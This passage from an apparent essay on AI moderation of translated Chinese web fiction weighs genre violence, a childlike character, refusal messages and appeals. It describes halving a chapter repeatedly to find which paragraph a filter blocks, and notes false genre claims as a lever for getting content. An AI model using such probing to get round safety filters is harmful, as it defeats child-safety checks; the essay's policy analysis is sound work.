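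The sect and the clan are fictional, but the reviewer should check whether the clan stands for a real group, as the rats in the Knin cartoon stood for Serbs. If the clan had the name, dress and religion of a real minority, and the narrator celebrated its destruction as a cleansing, the chapter could be hate speech despite its magical setting.

Knowledge of the genre matters most when the elder explains himself. He says that when you cut the grass you must pull out the roots, a Chinese idiom for leaving no survivors. In a political post about a real minority, this could be a call for genocide. A reader who knows the genre would recognise a villain's usual reasoning and expect the boy to return for revenge, perhaps 300 chapters later. Genre conventions won't settle every case, because some xianxia heroes also slaughter whole clans and are portrayed as right to do so. A company that bans glorifying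 graphic violence would have to decide whether such a chapter breaks its rule. In this chapter, the killers are villains and the author describes the bodies in only two paragraphs.

The audience at this point is a translator who has presumably already read the original. If the chapter later appears on a site that admits teenagers, the site can apply its own rules.

The least restrictive adequate response is therefore to translate the whole chapter faithfully, without a warning. The site can add a label for violence, and a site for young children can reject the chapter. If one paragraph did contain a working poison recipe, the chatbot could leave out the dangerous steps, mark the gap and translate the rest, which would be as safe as blocking the whole chapter.

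Anyone can falsely call a request xianxia, so designers can let unverified context count where a lie would do little damage and ignore it where the damage would be grave. A lie would gain very little in the case of this chapter, because an imaginary massacre with no usable instructions and no real target is equally harmless whether its author is a novelist or an impostor. A false label would be valuable to someone who wanted a real recipe or sexual material about children, so the label should make no difference to those requests.

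### Why the fire spirit is different

Genre can't justify sexual content involving a childlike character, so most of those questions don't apply to the fire-spirit chapter. In six of the seven nudity policies that Song and colleagues wrote, including the one for creative communities, the block on sexualising minors has no exceptions. The seventh exempts medical and educational images.

To determine whether the chapter contains such material, a reviewer has to read the Chinese sentences and work out which form each description refers to. If the author calls the child small and doll-like, and uses "enticing" only after the spirit has become a grown woman, the chapter may contain nothing forbidden. If the author describes the childlike form itself as alluring, the system should refuse, even if every fan considers the scene normal.

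The hardest version would be a transformation in which an admiring description continues from one form to the other, so that readers can't tell which parts describe the child and which describe the woman. A cautious company could reasonably decline to translate that paragraph. It should then tell the translator which paragraph is missing, rather than quietly rewriting it or suspending the account over one uncertain score.

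### Explaining and appealing a refusal

An error code such as "Prohibited Content" gives a translator almost no useful information. A better message would identify the rule, the paragraph that triggered it, and whether a filter or the model itself stopped the request. It would also explain how to request a review. In a case like the fire spirit's, it should add that an automatic block is not a finding of wrongdoing.

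People tend to supply their own explanations when a company gives none. Das and colleagues cite research on the question-and-answer site Quora, where Bengali Hindus accused the moderators of favouring Muslims and Bengali Muslims thought they favoured Hindus. A danmei translator who gets an unexplained refusal may likewise conclude that the company dislikes gay romance, when the cause was a mistranslated form of address.

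Explaining exactly why a text was blocked could help people evade the filter, so a company has good grounds for keeping scores and trigger words secret. Hiding which passage caused the block protects much less. If a single paragraph triggers it, a translator can find that paragraph by sending half the chapter, then half of the blocked half, and so on, which takes six steps in a chapter of 64 paragraphs. But an honest translator who tries this with the fire-spirit chapter may add several child-safety flags to their account.

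Explanations can also make a model less accurate. PolicyShiftGuard normally answers with a verdict and the number of the broken rule. When Song and colleagues trained a version to write out its reasoning first, its F1 score was 64.6 instead of 76.9, and longer answers take more time. A company could instead generate a fuller explanation only after a block. That explanation might not match what caused the decision, so a person handling an appeal should reread the blocked text.

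Reviewers who know a genre well are scarce and slow, so they should see only the cases that automatic checks can't settle. Suppose a site receives 10,000 chapters a day and a fast filter flags 2% of them, or 200. A slower model, given the policy, the community's notes and a plot summary, clears 150. At ten minutes each, the remaining 50 would take one person a little over eight hours. Covering several languages and genres would take more people, and reviewers would never see harmful chapters that the fast filter missed.

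Even a quick appeal can hurt a daily serial, since a three-day wait delays three chapters. Letting a decision cover more than one chapter can limit the harm. If a reviewer establishes that a character is 25, the system can record her age so that the same doubt doesn't block the next 400 chapters. The record should cover only her age, because a later chapter could still sexualise her in a flashback to childhood. If the company also records the genre and the reason for each reversal, it can use that data to test whether its filter treats genres alike.

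The person who hears an appeal should see more of the work than the first reviewer did, as the Oversight Board asked of Meta after the Argentine poem. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' posts, including small ones, to give specific reasons when they remove a post. Online platforms, except small ones, must also let users complain and may not leave those complaints entirely to automated systems. Legislators wrote these duties for hosted posts, and it is much less clear that they apply when a chatbot declines to translate a chapter. An AI company could offer the same protections voluntarily, starting with the blocks that carry the most serious accusations.
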